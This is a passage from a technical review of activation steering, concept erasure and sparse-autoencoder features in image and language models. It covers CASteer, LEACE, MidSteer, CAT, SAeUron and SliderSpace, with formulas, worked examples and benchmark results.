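At β = 1, the last step is ordinary projection, which removes the component of c along s. CASteer uses β = 2, which reverses that component. Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (5, 0), so that s·c = 3. With β = 1, c becomes (3.2, −2.4), which has a dot product of 0 with s and a length of 4 instead of 5. With β = 2, c becomes (1.4, −4.8), which has a dot product of −3 with s and a length of 5. Gaintseva and colleagues chose β = 2 because it preserves the length of c.

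Reversal adds the concept to patches that start with a negative dot product, because it turns a value such as −3 into +3. An optional clipping rule leaves these patches unchanged. Without clipping, a detector found 9 exposed body parts in images from SANA, a diffusion transformer, at strength β = 2 and 21 at β = 4. With clipping, it found 2 at each strength.

Scaling the subtraction by the dot product makes it much more effective. Subtracting a fixed amount from every patch lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from 78.5 to 72.7, while the unclipped method lowered it to 45.8. The fixed amount also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse more (FID 141 against 93), so subtracting a larger amount would not have solved the problem.

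#### Unsafe content, styles and characters

The main safety test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, often without explicitly asking for them. In pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector found 646 exposed body parts without steering and 7 after steering with clipping. It found 18 with the best earlier method and 121 with the better version of Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method. On 30,000 ordinary captions, FID improved slightly, from 14.0 to 13.0, and the CLIP score hardly changed.

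Removing several kinds of content at once was harder. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for seven kinds, including hate, violence and self-harm, into one. The share of pictures that a classifier judged inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 25.6%. That was only 1.4 percentage points lower than with the best competing method, and other methods did better in four of the seven categories. One direction probably can't represent such different kinds of picture.

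For styles, the language model GPT-4o judged whether pictures looked like a given artist's work. Steering against Van Gogh reduced recognition from 95% to 25% for prompts that named him, and from 95% to 86% for four other famous artists. Steering against the modern artist Kelly McKernan reduced recognition from 80% to 5% for McKernan, and from 83% to 81% for four other modern artists.

The Snoopy test also measured damage to pictures of other subjects. FID here compares pictures from the edited and original models, so a lower value means less change.

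| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey Mouse, CLIP score | Mickey Mouse, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | – | – |
| Gandikota and colleagues' erasure | 48.3 | 58.0 | 121.0 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| SPM, a small trained adapter | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| DoCo, which retrains the model | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| CASteer with clipping | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 31.8 | 37.1 |

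When CASteer removed Snoopy, Mickey Mouse remained recognizable but looked different, and even pictures of legislators changed. DoCo removed Snoopy almost as well and changed other images much less, so CASteer is not the most precise method for removing a named character. But DoCo failed to remove nudity, with 906 detections in its images, more than in the original model's.

### What LEACE guarantees

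These tests show how often a concept appears, but they can't prove that it is gone from the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, defined a standard for this. Activations "linearly guard" a concept if no linear predictor can use them to guess the concept better than a constant guess would, by any convex measure of error (one whose graph never bends downwards, such as squared error). They proved that this is equivalent to two simpler conditions:

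- The average activation is the same with and without the concept.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label.

Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. If the error measure is convex, the predictor's average error on each group is at least the error of always giving that average output. When both groups have the same mean, this output is the same for both, so always giving it does at least as well as the predictor.

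Projecting out the difference of means already makes the group averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine map that does so with the smallest mean squared change. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the concept and undoes the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, this simplifies to

x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] · d

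where d is the difference of means, μ the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. The number in brackets measures how much of the concept x contains, relative to the average. It uses Σ⁻¹d, the direction of a good linear probe, while the removal itself runs along d, in line with Sadeghi and Becker's results.

Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and (0, −1) with the concept, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) without it. The second number represents the topic, and the first equals the second, plus 1 when the concept is present. The difference of means is (1, 0), so projection sets the first number to 0 in every activation, which also removes that number's information about the topic. LEACE changes both (2, 1) and (1, 1) to (1.5, 1), and both (0, −1) and (−1, −1) to (−0.5, −1). This removes the concept but keeps information about the topic in both numbers. The mean squared change is 0.25, compared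 with 1.5 for projection.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which can still detect the concept when the averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative when used to rank examples. For example, if one group scores −1, −1, −1 and 3 and the other always scores 0, both average 0, but a random member of the second group outscores a random member of the first 75% of the time.

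The guarantee also applies only to the activations LEACE edited. Later layers are nonlinear and may recover the concept from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They used it to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

### Switching one concept to another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projection with β = 1 is a special case of LEACE. The proof requires activations with zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Then μ and Σ drop out of LEACE's formula, leaving x − (s·x)s, where s is d scaled to length 1.

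Real activations don't meet these conditions, so projection usually changes more than necessary. In Stable Diffusion XL, for example, removing chihuahuas at β = 2 lowered their CLIP score from 75.9 to about 47 with both CASteer and LEACE. The score for dogs in general fell from 66.3 to 54.1 with CASteer, but only to 65.0 with LEACE.

At β = 2, both formulas reverse a concept, which can also turn one concept into another. With a direction from motorcycles to horses, for example, they can turn horses into motorcycles, but they also turn motorcycles into horses.

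MidSteer makes the change in one direction only. Let a be the covariance of the activations with the label "horse", and b their covariance with "motorcycle". MidSteer finds the smallest affine change after which the covariance with "horse" equals b:

x + [aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / aᵀΣ⁻¹a] · (b − a)

The number in brackets measures how much "horse" the activation contains, and the rest of the formula replaces that with the corresponding amount of "motorcycle". If b = 0, it becomes LEACE.

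Suppose μ = 0, Σ is the identity, a = (0.2, 0) and b = (0, 0.2). For a horse at (2, 0), the bracket equals 0.4/0.04 = 10, so the horse moves by 10 × (−0.2, 0.2) to (0, 2). For a motorcycle at (0, 2), the bracket is 0, so the motorcycle does not move. Reversal would have swapped the two. The motorcycle stays in place only because a and b are at right angles.

The results in Stable Diffusion XL follow the same pattern:

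| Method | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | Motorcycle, FID | Cow, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| CASteer formula, β = 2 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE formula, β = 2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer, β = 1 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

Almost all of MidSteer's advantage over the LEACE formula comes from leaving existing motorcycles unchanged. Estimating the covariance matrix takes thousands of prompts, but one estimate works for every concept, and the finished map can be merged into the model's weights.

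MidSteer also replaced violence with peace. At β = 5, the CLIP score for peace on prompts about violence rose from 48.0 to 73.5 with MidSteer and to 64.3 with the CASteer formula. The score for violence fell by about the same amount with both, so MidSteer was mainly better at adding peace. It also changed pictures of anger more than the CASteer formula did (FID 168 against 141), perhaps because anger and violence overlap.

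The gains on language models were smaller. Using MidSteer to switch toxicity to helpfulness at β = 5 lowered Llama 2 7B's toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 but did not make the answers more helpful. The CASteer formula gave a score of 0.380 and badly damaged text about unrelated subjects. On Qwen 2.5 14B, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.265 to 0.245 at best.

### Steering only when needed

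Projection barely changes an activation that contains none of the concept. A constant shift changes harmless inputs as much as harmful ones, and Activation Transport's affine maps can also damage harmless inputs. One remedy is a gate that controls when to steer.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) generated 2,300 contrast pairs in which a safe and an unsafe prompt describe similar scenes, such as growing lettuce or marijuana indoors. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), averages a layer's activations over all tokens to get z and adds the same change to every token:

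α · C · (T(z) − z)

Here α is the strength and T is a small neural network, which can bend paths as well as stretch them. Training moves unsafe activations towards their safe counterparts and penalizes changes to activations that are already safe. The gate C is 1 if z resembles activations from unsafe prompts and 0 otherwise.

CAT was tested on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, which predicts image tokens in sequence. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that still produced unsafe pictures, followed by the CLIP score on ordinary captions. Each entry is the result from the best setting found, with or without a gate.

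| Method | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% / 0.35 | 31.7% / 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 9.6% / 0.34 | 12.2% / 0.32 |
| Activation Transport | 2.6% / 0.22 | 2.6% / 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% / 0.33 | 4.8% / 0.32 |

Activation Transport damaged the pictures so badly that they no longer matched their captions, and it looks safest only for that reason. The difference of means did little harm to ordinary pictures, so the objection to steering every input applies only to some methods.

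The gate contributed less than the method's name suggests. CAT's best result on Z-Image used no gate, so the penalty for changing safe activations must have protected ordinary pictures. On Infinity, Activation Transport without a gate reduced the CLIP score from 0.33 to 0.07. The score was 0.16 with a gate based on distance from the average unsafe activation, and 0.25 with a simpler, box-shaped gate, which let 13.5% of unsafe prompts through. On Z-Image, unsafe pictures were as common with the distance gate as without steering, so the gate probably almost never opened.

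Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gate that can open partway and acts on each token separately. At every steered layer, a logistic regression estimates the probability h that an activation t comes from unwanted text. The new activation is

(1 − h) · t + h · T(t)

where T can be any steering method. Training the gate took only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

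They compared methods at the strongest settings that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU scores by no more than 3%. Within these limits, adding the gate reduced the remaining toxicity by 18% to 65% across three language models and three steering methods. For instance, difference-of-means steering lowered toxicity on Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 25.5% to 13.7%, and adding the gate lowered it to 8.6%. The gate helps mainly by permitting stronger steering for the same loss of quality.

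In a test on harmless text, a language model was steered away from bananas and towards refusals. Without the gate, the model continued a story about an old man in a forest by making remarks about programming. With the gate, it kept telling the story even at twice the steering strength. In the image model DMD2, the gate blurred pictures of a chosen object much more than other pictures, but it usually blurred the whole picture instead of just the object.

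### Whether an erased concept can return

A prompt can describe a concept without naming it. After Gaintseva and colleagues used SPM or DoCo to remove Mickey Mouse, the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland" often still produced him. In 185 comparisons on indirect prompts like this one, people judged CASteer better at removing him 84% of the time and SPM better 2% of the time. CASteer probably does better because differently worded descriptions of Mickey Mouse produce similar cross-attention outputs.

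The concept can also reappear through layers that the method doesn't steer. In a test on removing anger from Stable Diffusion XL's images, steering any single cross-attention layer had almost no effect. Steering the last 36 layers was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, but it lowered Snoopy's CLIP score only to 57.2, while steering every cross-attention layer lowered it to 48.7. On Infinity, 30.4% of unsafe prompts still produced unsafe pictures when CAT steered only the text encoder, and 33.0% did when it steered only the image network. Steering both reduced this to 4.8%. But on Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone worked best, at 2.2%.

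In language models, a concept can bypass the edit even more directly. When MidSteer's erasure tests applied LEACE to the attention outputs of Llama 2 7B at β = 1, the setting with the guarantee, a judge model's score for horses fell only from 8.6 to 8.5 out of 10. The word "horse" in the prompt still enters the residual stream through the lookup table, and the MLP layers still process it. At β = 3 the score fell to 0.2, but the score for cows on prompts about cows also fell, from 8.4 to 3.3. In Stable Diffusion XL, where the prompt enters mainly through cross-attention, β = 1 lowered the CLIP score for horses from 71.0 to 57.1.

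This advantage may not extend to diffusion transformers that process text and image tokens together, and Gaintseva and colleagues did not test CASteer on models without cross-attention. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that steering leaves the unsafe capability in the model and that unusual or adaptive prompts may get around the steering. They recommend combining safeguards, such as steering and a filter that checks the generated images.

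## Directions found without naming a concept

To remove Snoopy from a model, someone has to think of Snoopy and write prompts about him, so concepts that nobody thinks of stay hidden. GANSpace avoided this problem for faces by taking the principal components of a GAN's latent codes and naming them afterwards. But principal components are all at right angles, so a layer can't have more of them than its activations have dimensions. If a model represents more concepts than that in overlapping directions, researchers need a method that allows overlap.

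### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs as follows:

1. Collect activations x from one layer while the model reads ordinary text. The text needs no labels.
2. An encoder computes how active each feature is: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). The maximum turns negative values into zeros.
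3. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activity and adds up the results: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

 ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many active features. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the network could otherwise reduce it by making activities tiny and directions long.

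Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It also equals 5 times the third, which gives a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the description with one active feature. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activities.

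To steer with a feature, one sets its activity to a chosen value c, which researchers call clamping:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

In the example, clamping the third feature to 16 adds 11 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (9.6, 12.8), while clamping it to 0 removes the feature's contribution. If the feature is inactive, clamping adds the fixed vector c·dᵢ, which is ordinary activation steering. Changing x directly, instead of replacing it with the edited reconstruction, keeps what the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

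### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

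One feature in that dictionary was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to mentions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activity. When a user then asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

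Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, says that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The announcement calls the method a "precise, surgical change" to the activations, but the effect was imprecise, since the bridge came up in answers to most questions.

A feature for errors in code gives better causal evidence. It responded to bugs in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. The researchers had identified the feature only from the text that activated it, which did not guarantee these effects. However, AxBench,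 a later benchmark, found sparse autoencoders uncompetitive for steering language models.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four timesteps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. They switched these blocks off one at a time, chose the four that affected the picture most, and trained an autoencoder on what each one adds to the residual stream. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts. Each autoencoder has 5,120 features for 1,280-dimensional activations.

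| Block | Part of the U-Net | What its features control |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | shrinking half | composition, including which things are in the scene |
| mid.0 | bottleneck | unclear; effects are subtle |
| up.0.0 | expanding half | local details, such as the buttons on a suit |
| up.0.1 | expanding half, next block | colour, texture, lighting and style |

The weak effect of mid.0 is surprising because Kwon and colleagues added smiles by editing the bottleneck. However, their models had no prompt that later blocks could use to undo the change.

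#### Tests of cause and effect

In one test, Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and switched on a single feature in the down.2.1 block, with the block's other features off. GPT-4o had already written a caption for each feature based on pictures that activated it. The new pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.19 to these captions, close to the 0.21 for the pictures that activated the feature most and above the 0.12 for random pictures.

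They also strengthened features in pictures where those features were already active, and measured the change in pixel colours. For up.0.1, the change was about three times as large inside the feature's active area as outside it (68.6 against 21.9). For down.2.1, the changes inside and outside were closer (101.4 against 78.7), as expected of features that control composition.

The main test, RIEBench, moves features from one picture to another. For example, the model draws one picture from the prompt "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and another from the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny", starting from the same noise. A segmentation program locates the animal in each picture. The researchers redraw the bunny, adding the features that were relatively more active in the pig and subtracting those that were more active in the bunny. The better edit is the one that brings the picture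 closer to the pig prompt, measured by CLIP similarity, for the same LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture.

The benchmark has 296 prompt pairs in nine categories of edit. Sparse autoencoder features beat individual neurons and a simple form of activation steering in every category except deleting objects, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere. But Surkov and colleagues call the simple steering "highly effective". This steering moves the whole difference in activations, and the feature edits came closer to it as they included more features. The main benefit of the feature dictionary is therefore that it lets someone move only part of the difference.

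Edits to colour, material, background and style relied mostly on up.0.1, and other edits relied mostly on up.0.0. Few edits used down.2.1, probably because the two pictures in each pair already had nearly the same composition.

The dictionaries also worked on ordinary Stable Diffusion XL without further training, but classifier-free guidance required a change in method. Suppose a feature changes the noise prediction by δ. Adding δ to the runs with and without the prompt changes the guided result by only δ, because guidance amplifies the difference between the two runs, and δ cancels out of that difference. Adding it to the prompted run alone, as with PixArt-α, changes the result by sδ, where s is the guidance strength. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the other changes the result by (2s − 1)δ, or 9δ at s = 5. The last option worked best. With the first, a tiger-texture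 feature had no visible effect even at twice the strength.

### Removing concepts with SAeUron

A dictionary can also help remove concepts. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one dictionary for styles and another for objects, each on a single block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on activations from all 50 timesteps. To find the features for a concept, they calculate each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with the concept and subtract its share in pictures without it, separately for every timestep. Only a few features score highly, about two per object on average.

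If a selected feature is more active than its average over a mixed set of pictures, SAeUron changes its activity to

γ · μᵢ · fᵢ

where μᵢ is the feature's average activity in pictures with the concept and γ is a negative number. With γ = −1, μᵢ = 2 and fᵢ = 3, the new activity is −6. The method therefore pushes the activation well past zero, much as CASteer reverses a concept at β = 2.

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, measures how often a classifier no longer finds the removed concept and how often it still recognizes everything else. SalUn, one of the methods in the table, retrains the weights that matter most for the concept.

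| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues' erasure | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 71.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

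SAeUron had the best average for styles but came second for objects, well behind SalUn, partly because removing an object often damaged the style. It slows generation by about 10%. Prompts optimized to bring back a removed concept rarely worked against SAeUron but often worked against the other methods.

The dictionaries needed no labels, but their training prompts covered the benchmark's own objects and styles. Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy on concepts absent from a dictionary's training data. Someone still has to choose the training pictures, which limits the method's ability to find concepts that nobody thought of. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that training without labels can also spread one concept over several features, and it adds labels to concentrate each concept in fewer features.

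### Matching features to named concepts

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, also use labels, but only after training the dictionary. They work in h-space, mostly with models that generate faces, and their main dictionary has 65,536 features. For each concept, such as smiling, they then train a linear map from the feature activities z to a change in the bottleneck:

Δh = Wz + b

Training uses CLIP to compare the change in the picture with the change in a description, as Kwon and colleagues did. The researchers then keep only the feature i with the largest weights in W and steer with

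Δh = α · zᵢ · Wᵢ

where Wᵢ is that feature's column of W and α is the strength. The direction Wᵢ comes from the training with CLIP, not from the dictionary. The dictionary's feature determines only how strongly to apply it at each position. Successful edits are therefore weak evidence that the dictionary itself contains a direction for smiling.

He and colleagues score edits by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes, both measured by classifiers. The last column shows the ratio for photographs they reconstructed without editing.

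| Attribute | CASL | Kwon and colleagues | Concept slider | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.21 |

CASL had the highest ratio for all five attributes, but its smaller leads may be due to chance, since each attribute had only 32 photographs and the scores varied widely. The comparison is also weak evidence of how concept sliders perform at their best, because their LPIPS here was between 0.49 and 0.57, compared with 0.06 for the age slider on generated pictures. For "young", the slider preserved the person's identity better than CASL did (a face-recognition similarity of 0.65 against 0.39).

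The best choice for detection was again different from the best choice for steering. The single best feature for smiling distinguished smiling faces from others 67% of the time, and the best 16 together did so 99% of the time. But steering with more than one feature made the edits less precise.

### SliderSpace

A user who types "picture of a monster" may want to see what kinds of monster the model can draw before deciding what to change. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, find the main ways in which pictures of one prompt vary and train a slider for each:

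1. Generate about 5,000 pictures from the same prompt with different starting noise. At every timestep, record the clean image that the model predicts.
2. Convert these images into CLIP vectors and run principal component analysis on them.
3. For each component v, train a LoRA that moves a picture's CLIP vector in that direction. With Δ as the change in the vector, training reduces 1 − cos(Δ, v).

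Kwon and colleagues used the same kind of loss for smiles, but replaced v with a difference between two texts. SliderSpace uses CLIP to analyse the finished pictures, while GANSpace analyses the model's internal codes, so SliderSpace can find only variation that CLIP captures. Its components are at right angles in CLIP's space but may still be entangled, as GANSpace's may be.

Most of the tests used SDXL-DMD, a four-timestep version of Stable Diffusion XL that tends to produce similar pictures every time. Finding 64 sliders took under two hours on one graphics card. For each of several prompts, Gandikota and colleagues made 2,500 pictures, each with three randomly chosen sliders switched on. These pictures varied more than the unmodified model's, as judged by a learned measure of visual similarity, and they matched the prompt about as well. People then compared grids of pictures, and the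 table shows how often they preferred SliderSpace.

| Compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with a language model's help | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |

Switching on random sliders is bound to add some variety, so the preference for usefulness is the more informative result.

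For art, the researchers took 64 sliders from the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist". As a reference, they used pictures made with the names of 4,388 artists whose styles the model can imitate, from a list that enthusiasts had compiled by hand. People found the slider pictures about as diverse as the reference pictures (54% to 46%) and more useful (63%). Measured by FID, ten of the discovered sliders covered the range of styles as well as 64 concept sliders trained from a language model's prompts. A discovered slider may not match any particular artist, so a concept slider is still better for someone who already knows which style they want.

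A general set of 64 sliders, based on 8,000 varied captions, improved SDXL-DMD's FID from 15.5 to 12.1. The slower Stable Diffusion XL scored 11.7.

### A feature's place and timestep

A feature in a language model has an activity at each token, while a feature in an image model has one at each position in the picture, and these activities change from timestep to timestep. Surkov and colleagues' program lets a user paint a feature onto part of a picture, for instance to give a pirate's face the texture of a tiger. Some features seem to represent a location. In mid.0, one was active on the bottom right of faces and another along the left edge of the main object.

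Timing also affects what a feature does. Features from up.0.1 began to have an effect later in denoising than those from down.2.1.

Researchers disagree about whether a feature should stay the same across denoising timesteps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several approaches. One trains a separate dictionary for each timestep and matches the features afterwards, while Surkov and colleagues reuse a dictionary from a single timestep. A third uses one dictionary for all timesteps but gives it the timestep as an input. The paper's own method learns features from the whole denoising process, so each feature has a time course.

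Reusing a dictionary across timesteps worked well in SDXL Turbo, where the active features stayed largely the same after the first few timesteps. It may work less well in diffusion transformers. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained a related kind of dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Without the timestep as an additional input, its dictionaries for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. If each layer has its own dictionary, features also have no set counterparts in other layers. *SharedSAE* (2026) tries to solve this with one dictionary for several U-Net blocks and all timesteps.

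### Labels that come afterwards

After training, someone has to name a feature, usually by looking at the examples that activate it most. The name may not fit the examples that activate it less. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this objection to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. By Anthropic's own scoring, text that activates the feature at its median level is irrelevant to the bridge.

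Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that weak activity is less specific, but argued that strong activity has the most influence on the model. This is a reasonable defence of the label for steering, which sets the feature to a high value, but a poor one for monitoring, where treating any activity as a mention of the bridge would produce mostly false alarms. A threshold would help. The steering demonstration used ten times the feature's highest natural activity, so it doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary levels.

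The post also reports that only seven of 22 safety-related features from the 1-million-feature dictionary had a counterpart among those listed for the 34-million-feature dictionary. A commenter objected that Anthropic's lists may be incomplete, so the true number could be higher. Anthropic says that its features represent only a small subset of the concepts in the model, and that finding them all with this method would take far more computation than training the model did.

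Image features are harder to label than text features. According to He and colleagues, a text feature can naturally be tied to a word, but a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, so the pictures that most activate a feature don't establish what it represents. Surkov and colleagues could get usable captions from GPT-4o only for features in down.2.1. When they generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to a feature's caption, the feature was active somewhere in only 60% of the pictures on average. Some of the misses may have occurred because the image model didn't draw what the prompt described.

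Labeling a direction by its effect can reduce the problem. For SliderSpace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each slider from pairs of pictures showing the slider's effect. Such a label describes the edit, but the slider could still act differently on another subject or at another strength. Choosing features by their effects may also improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reaches this conclusion for language models, and *D-Scope* (2026), which steers diffusion transformers with sparse autoencoders, cites that paper.

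## Replacing a fine-tuned model with fixed vectors

Concept sliders change a model's weights, while most other ways of steering image models change its activations. The two kinds of change are closely related. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W, a change ΔW in the weights gives

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz

so the layer's output changes by ΔWz. This term varies with z, and therefore with the prompt, the token and the timestep. A steering vector adds the same numbers every time.

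A rank-1 LoRA with column b and row a adds ΔWz = (a·z)b to the layer's output for input z. Suppose a = (1, 1) and b = (0, 2). For the input (1, 0), a·z = 1 and the LoRA adds (0, 2). For the input (1, 2), a·z = 3 and the LoRA adds (0, 6), which has the same direction but is three times as long. The fixed vector with the smallest squared error over these two inputs is the average of the two additions, (0, 4), which is too large for the first input and too small for the second. If a·z were 2 for every input, (0, 4) would replace the LoRA exactly.

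The same split works for any change of weights. With μ as the average input,

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

A steering vector can supply ΔWμ, which is constant. The remainder averages to zero, and no fixed vector at that layer can reproduce it. Whether a vector can replace fine-tuning depends on how much the remainder affects the generated text or image.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat a steering vector as a change to a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output. They compared vectors, LoRAs and ordinary fine-tuning of one matrix in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With all three, the model's preference for the target concept at first rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the change, then levelled off. The text was most coherent and relevant near strength 0 and became less so in both directions. The methods therefore share a trade-off, but similar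 curves don't prove that they change the text in the same way.

### LoRAs that add a single direction

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) recorded what trained LoRAs add. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on examples that imply something without stating it. In one task, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options, though neither was labeled as risky. They then tested whether the model would describe itself as a risk-taker.

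They put a rank-64 LoRA on a single layer and recorded its contribution at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The LoRA could have used 64 directions, but nearly every pair of contributions had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so it was in effect a rank-1 LoRA that added one direction with a varying weight.

With that weight fixed at its average, the extracted vectors worked in early layers on a task about the function 3x + 2, but less reliably than the LoRA. Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRAs on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both failed. The trained vectors also differed considerably between training runs, so several directions can produce the same behavior.

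### What first-order approximations can and can't replace

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out where in a transformer block a change of activations can imitate a change of weights. Their analysis is first-order, which means that it ignores products of small changes. The MLP in a current language model ends by multiplying a vector of intermediate values m by a matrix D. Fine-tuning can change both, so the output changes by about

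D·Δm + ΔD·m

Shifting the MLP's input affects only the first term. For example, if D never writes to the third coordinate of the residual stream, changing the input can't make it do so, but changing D can. Adding the shift after the MLP removes this restriction. Adding it after the whole block also covers changes in attention. These matter because, in the Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as long as the block's.

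The result assumes that changes are small, and it lets the shift depend on the activation. The paper's main method therefore trains a small network after each block instead of a fixed vector. On six benchmarks, this method came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Fixed vectors, one per layer, fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points in the four models tested. The largest gap was on ListOps, a set of long nested calculations, where Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% with fixed vectors and 77.1% after full fine-tuning.

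Adila and colleagues also show that even their adapters can't express everything that fine-tuning can, and vice versa. A block outputs x + F(x), where x is the stream that bypasses the MLP and F(x) is the MLP's contribution. A fixed vector can't rescale either term. Retraining the MLP's last matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, while an adapter after the block acts on their sum. If x and F(x) lie along the same direction, doubling one and halving the other requires both retraining and an adapter.

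#### Converting a LoRA into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a finished LoRA and compute a vector from it. An activation h depends on the input x and the LoRA's scale s. Near s = 0,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The derivative is the direction in which the activation starts to move as the scale increases. It still depends on x, so the steering vector is its average over many prompts. For the rank-1 example above, the derivative is (a·z)b, and its average over the two inputs is again (0, 4).

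This approximation has two sources of error, and Kunda and colleagues prove a bound on each. One is curvature. If a coordinate changes by 2s + s², the approximation 2s is nearly right at s = 0.1 (0.20 instead of 0.21) but poor at s = 1 (2 instead of 3). The other is variation between prompts, which averaging discards.

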